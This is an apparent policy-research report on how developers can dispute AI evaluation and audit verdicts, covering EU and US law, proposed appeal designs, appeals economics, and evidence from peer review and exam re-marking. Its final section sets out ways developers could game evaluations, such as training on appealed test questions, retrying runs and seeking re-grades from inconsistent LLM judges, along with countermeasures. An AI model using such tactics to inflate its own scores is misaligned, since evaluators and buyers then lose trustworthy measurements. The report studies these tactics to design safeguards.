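
CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, objected to this power when it appeared in the draft. Its *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) argued that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on, and that an implementing regulation can't add powers that the Act doesn't contain. The group also complained that developers would have no right to be heard, and warned that blocking a model could disrupt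 many products built on it and might be technically impossible for open-source models.

The Commission kept the power in the final regulation. The complaint about hearings is only partly right, because Article 94 of the Act gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. CCIA Europe's argument about the limits of the Commission's power is harder to dismiss, and a court may have to settle it.

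A developer's position under EU law therefore depends heavily on the kind of decision it faces:

| Decision | What the developer can do | By when | Does the decision apply in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notified body withdraws a certificate | Use an appeal procedure | Not specified in Article 44 | Not specified in Article 44 |
| A model passes the computing threshold | Argue that it poses no systemic risk | In its notification, due within two weeks | Article 52 doesn't suspend the duties |
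| The Commission designates a model as a systemic risk | Request a reassessment, with new reasons | No earlier than six months after the decision | Yes |
| The Commission proposes a fine | Answer in writing | Within a period of at least 21 days | There is no fine until the Commission decides |
| The Commission imposes a fine | Go to court | Normally within two months | Yes, unless a court suspends it |
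| The Commission orders an urgent measure | Be heard, possibly afterwards, or go to court | Normally within two months for a court case | Yes, unless the Commission or a court lifts it |

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each large developer will then have to hire an auditor every year.

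According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, and can't have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and copies go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The penalty for breaking the law is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

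The new AI audit laws do not appear to include a way to appeal an auditor's finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the main US laws and bills on independent AI audits and lists no appeal procedure for Illinois, California or Connecticut. The comparison may leave out details, so it is weaker evidence than the text of the statutes.

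If the Illinois law is silent, the developer and its auditor will have to agree in their contract on how to settle disputes. An adverse finding also wouldn't establish that the developer broke the law. The attorney general would presumably have to prove a violation, and the developer could then argue that the audit is bad evidence, but that could happen long after the report came out. The developer has 30 days to publish, so if a dispute lasts two months, customers will be able to read the report for half that time.

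California passed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want the status must obtain it by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer that gets a bad result from a voluntary evaluation can ignore it or try another IVO, so it has little need to appeal. That would change if insurers or large customers started requiring an IVO's approval.

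Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026, setting up a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. For example, if a job applicant sued the maker of a hiring tool for discrimination, the company could point to its successful verification. A company that wrongly failed would lose this advantage and have good reason to appeal. The applicant would have an equally good reason to contest a false pass, but their comparison lists no procedure for either.

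### Federal bills in the US

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. In June, two members of Congress released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which independent verification organizations (IVOs) would audit leading models twice a year. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs. The draft would bar lawsuits against an IVO over its work unless it had committed willful misconduct.

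Immunity would help IVOs report bad results, because a small evaluator might otherwise soften a correct finding if it couldn't afford a lawsuit from a much larger company. But a developer that lost customers because of a careless test would have no claim against the IVO, and neither would people harmed by a model that the IVO had carelessly passed. The immunity would be easier to justify if the draft gave developers a right to appeal, but Kalkar and colleagues don't list one.

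The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would also require assessments every six months from IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. The news publication Transformer compared a revised version of the bill with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would intervene earliest, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

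Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress that would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. Kalkar and colleagues report that the government would have to show an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The event would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* similarly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But Illinois uses its definition to decide which risks are serious enough to regulate, while Anthropic's bill would use its threshold to decide when the government could stop a release.

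Companies could probably go to court under any of these bills, because US law usually allows a challenge to a federal agency's final decision. The bills differ in whether the developer or the agency has to go to court first. If an agency can block a model on its own, the model stays off the market while the developer sues, and judges mostly ask whether the agency acted reasonably, but if the agency needs a court order, the model stays available until the agency wins.

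### Who should have the burden of proof?

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence didn't show it. If Anthropic had needed approval based on that report, the government might have refused it, but the government would almost certainly have failed if it had needed to prove that the models were dangerous.

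One argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks, so a developer might be unable to prove that a safe model is safe, however much testing it paid for. Officials with the power to block models could also use it to punish a company they disliked or to help its rivals, and a judge would be a check on them. CCIA Europe's point about products built on general-purpose models also applies, because wrongly blocking one model could hurt thousands of businesses that use it.

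The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite economic research by Shavell (1983), who argued that people engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than anyone else but may invest too little in understanding them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that companies should pay for verification, much as drug companies pay fees to have their products reviewed before sale. The same reasoning supports making developers prove their case. If the government has the burden, a developer can make a ban less likely by withholding evidence. Waiting until a catastrophe is imminent may also be too late, especially for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

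How strong the proof should be is a separate question, and it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of blocking a safe model, and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected harm from release, *pH*, is greater than the expected cost of blocking, (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives:

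$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If wrongly blocking a model costs $1 billion and wrongly releasing it costs $19 billion, the government should block the model when the probability of danger exceeds 5%. US civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. That test would be right only if the two mistakes cost the same. At a 40% probability of danger, it would allow the release even though the expected cost is $7.6 billion for releasing the model and $0.6 billion for blocking it.

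The formula doesn't settle the argument, because nobody knows *p* or *H* with any precision. Someone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify blocking almost any model. But the losses from blocking a model also depend on how long the block lasts, so a low standard of proof makes more sense for a short pause than for a permanent ban. The Commission's procedure roughly follows this logic. It requires a prima facie finding for urgent measures and a much fuller process for fines. But the regulation sets no time limit on urgent measures, so an order based on thin evidence could last a long time.

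### Three proposals for settling audit disputes

Researchers have proposed more detailed appeal procedures than most of the laws contain. Brundage and colleagues include one in their plan for audits of leading AI companies, and Kalkar and colleagues design one for IVOs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits with a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI systems increasingly do for them.

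In a comprehension audit, an auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until its staff show they understand it.

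Even careful auditors would generate disputes. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, if auditors wrongly failed 5% of the work that staff understood, a company with no real failures would have a 58% chance of at least one false fail in 17 audits.

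### Disputes over access to evidence

Kalkar and colleagues describe the most developed process for handling a developer that refuses to hand over evidence. Before testing begins, the IVO writes a plan stating what it wants to find out and what information it needs, and an oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate. A developer that objects must propose an alternative. For example, if an IVO asks for a model's complete training data, the developer might offer to run searches on the IVO's behalf. If they can't agree, an arbitration authority decides whether the searches are good enough, and its decision is final and legally binding.

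The idea comes partly from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms propose other ways to meet a request for data. The idea would have changed METR's position in its November assessment, because METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company decline individual requests.

If the evidence doesn't exist or the developer still won't supply it, the IVO would say in its report what it couldn't assess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. This would work well if buyers and regulators treated the result as a reason for caution. If they treated it as neutral, a developer that expected to fail would be better off refusing access.

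Bodkin and colleagues use a stricter rule for a similar problem. If the audit meeting doesn't take place within the allowed time, the work goes on hold, as it would after a failure, until the meeting happens. The developer therefore gains nothing by avoiding the auditor, but staff who missed the meeting for a good reason would face the same delay.

### Disputes over the finding itself

All three proposals let the developer respond, but at different times. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions before the audit is final. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with an explanation of how it dealt with them. Readers could then see which side had conceded, which METR's early reviews didn't show. If the two sides still disagreed, they could use arbitration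 or a similar process, as long as it didn't significantly delay the audit. Brundage and colleagues don't specify who would arbitrate or whether the result would be binding.

Kalkar and colleagues have the developer respond formally after the final findings. The developer can fix the problem or dispute the finding. If it fixes the problem, the IVO retests the system and checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. A technical dispute goes to a panel of one or more IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation. A fund administrator, not the developer, chooses the panel and pays it from a reserve. This makes the appeal more independent than most in credit rating.

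Kalkar and colleagues say the panel would give an independent opinion, but they don't say that the original IVO has to follow it. If the IVO doesn't have to, a developer can use the panel to dispute a result but not to appeal it. Complaining to the oversight body might be more effective. That body would review some evaluations after credible complaints and could make an IVO redo an unsupported analysis at the IVO's expense.

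Unresolved issues would stay in the assessment record, but the public might not see them, because only the developer and the oversight body would automatically receive the full record. The public would get a shorter statement with the overall result and the test's conditions and limitations. Adding unresolved disputes to that statement would be a small change that would let customers know about an objection without reading confidential evidence.

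Bodkin and colleagues propose the process closest to an ordinary appeal. Staff first get a draft report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal the published finding to an audit review board, which can meet both sides or assign a new audit team. The board should rely mainly on records of the original meeting, because staff could learn before a second meeting what they hadn't known at the first. A software test doesn't have this problem, since an evaluator can run the same version of a model again. The board might be a regulator or an accrediting body, but a company that ran its own audits could use an internal team instead, which would be much less independent.

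| | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues | Bodkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer can respond | Before the audit is final | After the final findings | On a draft, and again on appeal |
| Who considers a disputed finding | An arbitrator, for example | A panel of uninvolved IVOs | An audit review board |
| Can they change the finding? | Not specified | Not clearly | Yes |
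| Does the finding apply in the meantime? | Not specified, but the dispute shouldn't hold up the audit | Not specified | Yes |

### Restrictions during an appeal

Only Bodkin and colleagues say what happens to a finding while an appeal is pending. Any restrictions stay in force until the board changes the finding or the staff fix the problem, so a developer can't release a model by filing a weak appeal and waiting. Developers with valid appeals are also delayed for as long as the board takes to decide.

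Keeping restrictions in force makes most sense when a mistaken release would be hard to undo. For a leaderboard score or a purchasing decision, a note that the developer disputes the result would usually be enough. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to check everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, so a single rule for all IVO findings would probably be a mistake.

A deadline for the decision would limit the harm from a false fail, but none of the three proposals sets one. Brundage and colleagues come closest, asking that there be no significant delay. Fitch's two-day target for many credit rating appeals would be too short for a dispute that required new tests of an AI model. But a review board that relied on the recording of a 90-minute meeting could reasonably decide within a week or two.

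## When do disputes make verdicts more accurate?

Disputes make verdicts more accurate when they correct more mistakes than they cause. That depends partly on who can object, because a party that benefits from a mistake won't complain about it. The main procedures in AI evaluation and neighbouring fields differ widely on this point:

| Verdict | Who can dispute it | On what grounds | Who decides | Does the verdict stand meanwhile? | What the public sees |
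|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic | A passage contains non-public information | Anthropic, for redactions only | METR has not yet published it | The report, with notes on important redactions |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index score | The company | The draft missed something the company had published | The researchers | They have not yet published it | The final score |
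| MLPerf result | Competing submitters | A submitter broke the rules | The companies themselves, then a review process | MLCommons has not yet published it | The final result |
| Rejected bug report on HackerOne | The finder | The company broke a promise or departed from industry standards | Usually the company | Yes | Usually nothing |
| CVE record | Anyone | The record is wrong or incomplete | The CNA, then the organisations above it | Yes | The record, sometimes with a DISPUTED tag |
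| Fitch credit rating | The issuer | New relevant information | A partly new committee | An existing rating does, sometimes with a warning | Successful appeals only |
| Credit rating of an insurer's bond | US insurance regulators | The rating is at least three notches too high | A group of state regulators | Yes | An anonymised summary |
| EU fine on an AI developer | The developer | Errors of fact or law | The Court of Justice | Yes, unless the court suspends it | The court's judgment |
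| Illinois audit finding | The developer, if its contract allows | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The developer has 30 days to publish | A summary and a redacted report |

In five of the table's nine rows, only the organisation being judged can object. Competing MLPerf submitters, bug finders and insurance regulators mostly look for results that are too favourable. CVE records are the only verdicts in the table that anyone can dispute.

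### Shavell's case for appeals

The best-known economic argument for appeals is in Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). A party that loses a case often knows whether the court made a mistake. If wrongly judged parties appeal more often than rightly judged ones, the higher court can concentrate on a small group of cases that contains many of the errors. Making every trial more careful could cost more, because money would also be spent on cases the court would have got right anyway.

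Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996) gives the exact condition. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be what a wrongly judged party can expect to gain from an appeal, *R*<sub>n</sub> what a rightly judged party can expect to gain, and *c* the cost of appealing. Only wrongly judged parties will appeal if:

$$R_c > c > R_n$$

Suppose a pass is worth $1 million to a developer, and the reviewer reaches the right answer 85% of the time. A developer with a false fail can expect to gain $850,000 from an appeal, and one whose system is deficient can expect $150,000. If an appeal costs $50,000 to prepare, both will appeal. Shavell's remedy is to charge a fee. A $200,000 fee would raise the total cost to $250,000, so only the developer with the false fail would still appeal. If preparing an appeal cost more than $850,000, a subsidy could make it worthwhile for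 that developer.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1995), doubted that this separation could last. If judges knew that only wronged parties appealed, they could reverse every appealed decision, and then everyone would appeal. Shavell replied that judges don't do this in practice, and that lawyers would think it improper for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for reversal. An AI evaluator could get the same protection by mixing disputed and undisputed verdicts without telling the reviewer which are which.

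### Does AI evaluation meet the conditions?

Developers usually know when an evaluator has made a technical mistake. For example, an engineer with the error log can see that a test stopped at a missing function name. Developers find it much harder to tell whether a judgment about quality or risk was wrong. Researchers who submit papers to conferences have the same difficulty. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance when the real rate was about 26%. Co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. People this optimistic will appeal correct verdicts in good faith, and a fee based on their true chances may not stop them.

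The right fee is also hard to set because a pass is worth far more to some developers than to others. If a pass were worth $100 million, a developer with a deficient system could expect $15 million from an appeal, and a $200,000 fee would hardly deter it. The same fee would stop a start-up whose pass is worth $200,000 from appealing even an obvious mistake. The fee would have to rise with the value of a pass, which the evaluator may not know.

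Shavell's comparison of costs works differently when software does the grading, because repairing a faulty test once corrects every verdict that depended on it, including verdicts on developers who never complained. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, raised the scores of all seven models. One well-documented objection can therefore improve the test and replace many separate appeals.

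However, an evaluator may take less care if it expects appeals to catch its mistakes. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) models a criminal judge who dislikes both harmful errors and reversals. Suppose an uncorrected error causes an evaluator 10 units of regret and a reversal causes 2. Without appeals, every error causes 10 units. If appeals correct 85% of errors, the average regret per error falls to 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 2 = 3.2, so the evaluator has less reason to be careful. If a reversal caused 20 units instead, the average would be 18.5, and the evaluator would have more reason to be careful than without appeals. Any loss of care would do the most damage among false passes, because developers don't appeal them.

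Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, explains why it matters whether both sides can appeal. In his model, a party appeals if the decision is too far from the correct one to be worth accepting. The judge can predict this and stays close enough to the correct decision to avoid an appeal, so the threat improves decisions even if nobody appeals. Suppose an AI model deserves a score of 70, and an appeal costs as much as three points are worth. If both the developer and a rival can appeal, the evaluator has to choose a score between 67 and 73 to avoid an appeal. If only the developer can, the evaluator still can't go below 67, but it could award 95 without risking an appeal, and might be tempted to if it relies on developers for access or income.

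### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 systems, of which 200 are deficient. It correctly fails 180 of these and wrongly passes the other 20. It also wrongly fails 80 of the 800 sound systems, so it makes 100 errors in total.

Appeals come from all 80 developers who received a false fail and from 100 of the 180 who received a correct one. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time overturns 68 of the 80 false fails and, by mistake, 15 of the 100 correct ones. This leaves 12 false fails and raises the number of false passes from 20 to 35, so total errors fall from 100 to 47.

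The reviewer in this example is less reliable than the evaluator, which got 90% of its verdicts right. Appeals still remove more than half of the errors because 44% of appealed verdicts are wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts. Shavell's argument is usually presented with a more accurate higher court, but a mediocre reviewer can also help if wrongly judged developers appeal much more often than correctly judged ones.

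Whether these appeals are worthwhile depends on what each error costs. They correct 68 false fails and create 15 false passes, or about 4.5 corrections for each new false pass. If a false pass costs more than about 4.5 times as much as a false fail, the appeals did net harm. More generally, if *W* wrongly failed systems and *R* rightly failed ones go to appeal, and the reviewer is right with probability *a*, the break-even ratio is:

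$$\frac{aW}{(1-a)R}$$

The ratio falls to 2.5 if all 180 developers with deficient systems appeal, and rises to about 15 if the reviewer is right 95% of the time. Appeals like these would clearly help on a coding leaderboard, where a false pass may do no more harm than a false fail. But a false pass could easily do hundreds of times more harm than a false fail on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. Buyers would have some reason to worry in either case, because appeals raise the share of passing systems that are deficient from 2.7% to 4.3%.

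An evaluator can improve the ratio by turning away weak appeals. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, argues that courts should not hear appeals with a low initial chance of success, and should screen those with a middling chance before deciding whether to hear them. For example, an evaluator could send a complaint about a wrong answer key straight to a reviewer, but ask for a short summary of the evidence before reopening a judgment about risk.

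### Checking the passes

In this example, rechecking a random sample of passes does little to offset the extra false passes and can do harm. Only 20 of the 740 systems the evaluator first passed are deficient. A random quarter of the 740 would contain about 5 deficient systems and 180 sound ones. The same reviewer would catch about 4 of the 5 but wrongly fail 27 of the 180. If two independent reviewers had to agree before the evaluator withdrew a pass, they would still catch about 4 deficient systems and would wrongly fail only about 4 sound ones.

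Disputes from third parties can do better, because rivals and customers may know which passes look suspicious. Suppose they dispute 16 of the 20 original false passes and 40 of the 720 correct ones. The reviewer would then overturn about 14 false passes and 6 correct ones. The expected errors under each arrangement are:

| | False fails | False passes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's first verdicts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
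| After developers' appeals | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Appeals, and one reviewer rechecks a quarter of the first passes | 39 | 31 | 70 |
| Appeals, and two reviewers recheck a quarter of the first passes | 16 | 31 | 47 |
| Appeals, and third parties dispute some of the first passes | 18 | 21 | 39 |

With third-party disputes, there are 62 fewer false fails than at the start and, on average, only 1.4 more false passes. A false pass would have to be about 44 times as harmful as a false fail before the process did net harm. These results depend on third parties choosing well which passes to dispute. If they disputed passes at random, they would do no better than the single reviewer in the third row. Third parties would also need to see some of the evidence.

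Random checks are more useful for keeping an evaluator honest. Shavell's 2006 article compares them with appeals. Suppose an evaluator gains 1 unit from each undeserved pass it gives and loses 9 units if a check exposes one. By Shavell's formula, the evaluator is better off being honest if checks cover more than a tenth of its verdicts. But someone has to keep paying for the checks even if the evaluator never misbehaves, whereas the threat of an appeal can deter misbehavior without anyone appealing.

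### Author rebuttals in peer review

Peer review at AI conferences lets researchers measure what happens when people contest a judgment. Reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) compared the scores before and after this exchange at ICLR, a large AI conference. Reviewers raised 17% of scores in 2024 and 23% of more than 46,000 scores in 2025, and lowered about 1% in each year. Nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the replies were no longer there afterwards, so the changes probably affected many acceptances.

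It is less clear whether the replies caused the changes. The best predictors of a change were a reviewer's own first score and the scores of the paper's other reviewers. Many changes came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have written a proper reply. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, found much the same in more than 4,000 reviews from ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Replies had a small but statistically significant effect, and the final score depended largely on the first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an estimate that score changes at that conference probably affected acceptance for only 6.6% of papers.

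In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) simulated reviewers who moved towards one another without learning anything. They fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round scores, then gave each simulated review the final score of a real review that had started with the same score and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. In the 2025 simulation, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, compared with 0.33 in reality. Conformity alone could therefore account for about 60% of the increase in agreement.

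The replay also selected worse papers. The share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7% for 2025, and by about three points for 2024. Reviewers raise low scores much more often than they lower high ones. In 2025 they raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the others for the same paper, and lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above. If the reviewer who gave the low score is the only one who noticed a serious flaw, persuading that reviewer to raise it makes the average score less accurate.

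Arbuzov and colleagues show that more agreement after a dispute isn't evidence of a better decision. They don't show that real rebuttals made ICLR's decisions worse, because real authors can correct misunderstandings and improve their papers. Their measure of quality also captures only what a paper's reviewers have in common, since nobody can observe a paper's true quality.

In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, and authors answered each set of reviews separately. If the replies had helped reviewers see a paper's true quality, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the correlation between the committees' average scores for 882 papers was 0.575 before the replies and discussion and 0.586 afterwards. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by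 the other. The replies may have corrected some mistakes, but they apparently did little to reduce how much the outcome depended on who the reviewers were.

### Re-marking school exams in England

School exams provide much larger numbers. In England, schools can ask an exam board to review the marking of GCSEs, which most students take at 16. The exam regulator Ofqual reports in *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) that schools challenged 243,150 GCSE grades in summer 2025. The boards raised 24.1% of them and lowered fewer than 0.1%.

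Individual marks moved down much more often than grades did. About 30% of the changes to marks on GCSE exam papers and coursework were reductions. Grades hardly ever fell, because schools mostly challenge results just below a grade boundary, as Ofqual (2016) noted in an earlier review. If a grade needs 60 marks, a student with 59 can gain a grade from one extra mark but will usually lose nothing from one fewer. A student who deserved 59 but got 60 has no reason to ask for a review. Even if examiners decide every review correctly, the process will therefore raise grades that were too low but leave grades that were too high unchanged.

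Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) is unusual because it measured accuracy. Thirty-two experienced examiners re-marked 280 disputed scripts from three exams by several methods. Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging marks from several examiners who hadn't seen the original marking. The original marks were within two marks of this estimate 74% of the time. When two examiners marked a script separately and then agreed on a mark, the agreed mark was within two marks of the estimate 86% of the time.

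All the review methods brought marks closer to the estimated true score than the original marking had, which is good evidence that reviews can work. The two-examiner method was the most accurate, but its lead may be partly an artefact, because the pairs started from some of the same marks that Ofqual averaged to estimate the true score. The existing method, in which one examiner checks the original marking, came second. A fresh mark by a single examiner and a rule that ignored small changes were both less accurate.

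The study also provides some evidence that examiners are more lenient when they review a real student's script. In one exam, the original reviewers had lowered the mark on 23% of the scripts. Examiners using the same procedure in the study lowered it on 38%, though both groups raised it on about the same share. Ofqual suggests that examiners may hesitate to take marks from a real candidate, but they may also have become stricter in the months between the original reviews and the study. Schools Week reported a similar account by Ofqual's chair, Amanda Spielman, who said that papers that had gained marks on appeal did not get higher grades when they were later re-marked in the controlled study.

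In summer 2016, Ofqual changed the rules so that an examiner reviewing a mark could change it only to correct an error, not because they held a different but equally reasonable opinion. Schools Week later reported that reviewers had changed a mark without finding an error on just under 7% of the papers Ofqual sampled. The sample included the papers with the largest increases, so the rate for ordinary papers could be different. A second opinion is not necessarily more accurate than the first, so an AI evaluator could use the same rule when people or LLM judges grade open-ended answers.

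### What an overturn rate can't tell you

An overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. In the worked example it is 83 out of 180, or 46%. Suppose a much better evaluator has only 8 false fails, and those 8 developers appeal along with 10 whose systems deserved to fail. The same reviewer would again overturn about 46% of the appealed verdicts, although this evaluator wrongly failed only a tenth as many systems. The rate leaves out every false pass that nobody disputed. It also includes verdicts that the reviewer overturned by mistake, which were 15 of the 83 in the original example.

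A low overturn rate is also hard to interpret. The verdicts may be sound, the reviewer may be reluctant to contradict a colleague, or developers with good cases may have decided not to appeal. A high rate can mean that people dispute only what they can easily prove, as companies can when they claim missing points on the Transparency Index. And a successful dispute may make little practical difference, as the FTC found with credit reports.

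To measure accuracy, an evaluator would have to re-grade undisputed cases as well as disputed ones. It could draw random samples of disputed fails, undisputed fails and passes, then remove the developer's name, the original verdict and any sign of a dispute. At least two experts who had not worked on the cases would grade each one separately, then resolve their differences. The evaluator could then compare their grades with the verdicts from before and after the appeals to see whether the appeals had made the verdicts more accurate.

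In the worked example, suppose the experts re-grade 60 verdicts from each group and find errors in 27 of the disputed fails, none of the undisputed fails and 2 of the passes. Scaling up these results gives an estimate of 81 errors among the 180 disputed fails and about 25 among the 740 passes, or 106 in total, which is close to the true figure of 100. But the estimate for passes is based on only two errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 false passes to 85. The evaluator should therefore re-grade far more passes than fails.

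Experts who re-grade cases to measure accuracy should not see the original grades, but reviewers who decide appeals may be able to. Ofqual's study cites research by Murphy (1979), in which examiners differed from the original mark by 2.7 marks on average when they could see it and by 5.5 when they couldn't. So an evaluator that showed the experts its grades would look more accurate than it was. A reviewer deciding an appeal can use the original grader's notes to avoid overlooking something, which may be why a check of the original marking did better than a single fresh mark. The evaluator should still hide the complainant's identity from that reviewer if it can.

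Blind re-grading would take fairly little work for many automated tests, because an evaluator with good logs wouldn't have to run the models again. Datacurve did part of this in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, but did not compare disputed verdicts with undisputed ones. For findings about catastrophic risk, re-grading could show only whether other experts agree with the evaluator, not whether the evaluator was right.

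## How can an appeal process be gamed, and what limits the gaming?

Developers can game an appeal process by using it to learn the test, retry until they pass by chance, persuade an LLM judge to change a correct grade, delay a verdict or put pressure on the evaluator. Evaluators can limit all of these, but most of the safeguards also make an appeal slower or harder for a developer whose system should have passed.

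### Learning the test

To dispute a grade properly, a developer needs to see the question, its model's answer and the grader's reason. The developer can then train its next model on that question. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, scoring 70%. The developer appeals all 60 failing grades, loses every appeal, and trains a new version on those 60 questions. If the new version gets 45 of them right and still answers the other 140 correctly, its score rises to 92.5%, even if it is no better at anything else.

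Pass-or-fail results can also reveal answers. If a multiple-choice question has four options, a developer that can resubmit and see its result on each question needs at most three tries to work out the answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can gain from this kind of material. It studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their prompt. Developers that serve their own models see every prompt the leaderboard sends them. The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. It gained little on other tasks.

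LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the claim about Chatbot Arena, but many automated verdicts also come from a fixed set of questions and an LLM judge. The experiment is therefore a good guide to what developers could gain from appealing those verdicts.

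An evaluator can retire every question that a developer has seen, but it has to replace them with new ones of similar difficulty. If it only deleted the 60 questions the model failed, the model would have a perfect score on the rest. If each new question costs $500 to write and check, a single appeal would cost $30,000.

The evaluator can also keep a sealed set of equally difficult questions that no developer has seen. If a new version scores 92% on the old set and 71% on the sealed one, its developer has probably trained on the old questions. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in a sealed set, and many mistakes remained in Humanity's Last Exam even after a paid public search for them.

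Alternatively, a cleared third party can examine the failed questions for the developer. This person signs a confidentiality agreement, has no role in training models, and tells the developer only what kind of fault they found, such as a wrong answer key. The questions stay secret, but an outsider may miss a fault that the model's own engineers would notice.

Evaluators who test people also have to guard against cramming. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which staff get too little notice of a meeting to catch up on work they never understood. Auditors can also depart from their planned questions if an answer sounds rehearsed.

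### Trying again until the system passes

A developer can also ask for a re-test after each bad run and keep the best result. If a system passes 30% of its runs, one re-test raises its chance of passing at least once from 30% to 51%, and four re-tests raise it to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

Developers can also raise their scores by asking for re-grades if the judge is inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists a flip rate of 0% on some questions but 46% on one coding question. A developer would only ask for a re-grade when its model had failed, so the judge's random errors would gradually turn fails into passes.

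The best-known dispute about repeated tries also concerns Chatbot Arena. LMArena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, then published a score only for the model each developer released. Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. To see how much a developer could gain from luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI developer where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

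LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from that error. The published margins imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

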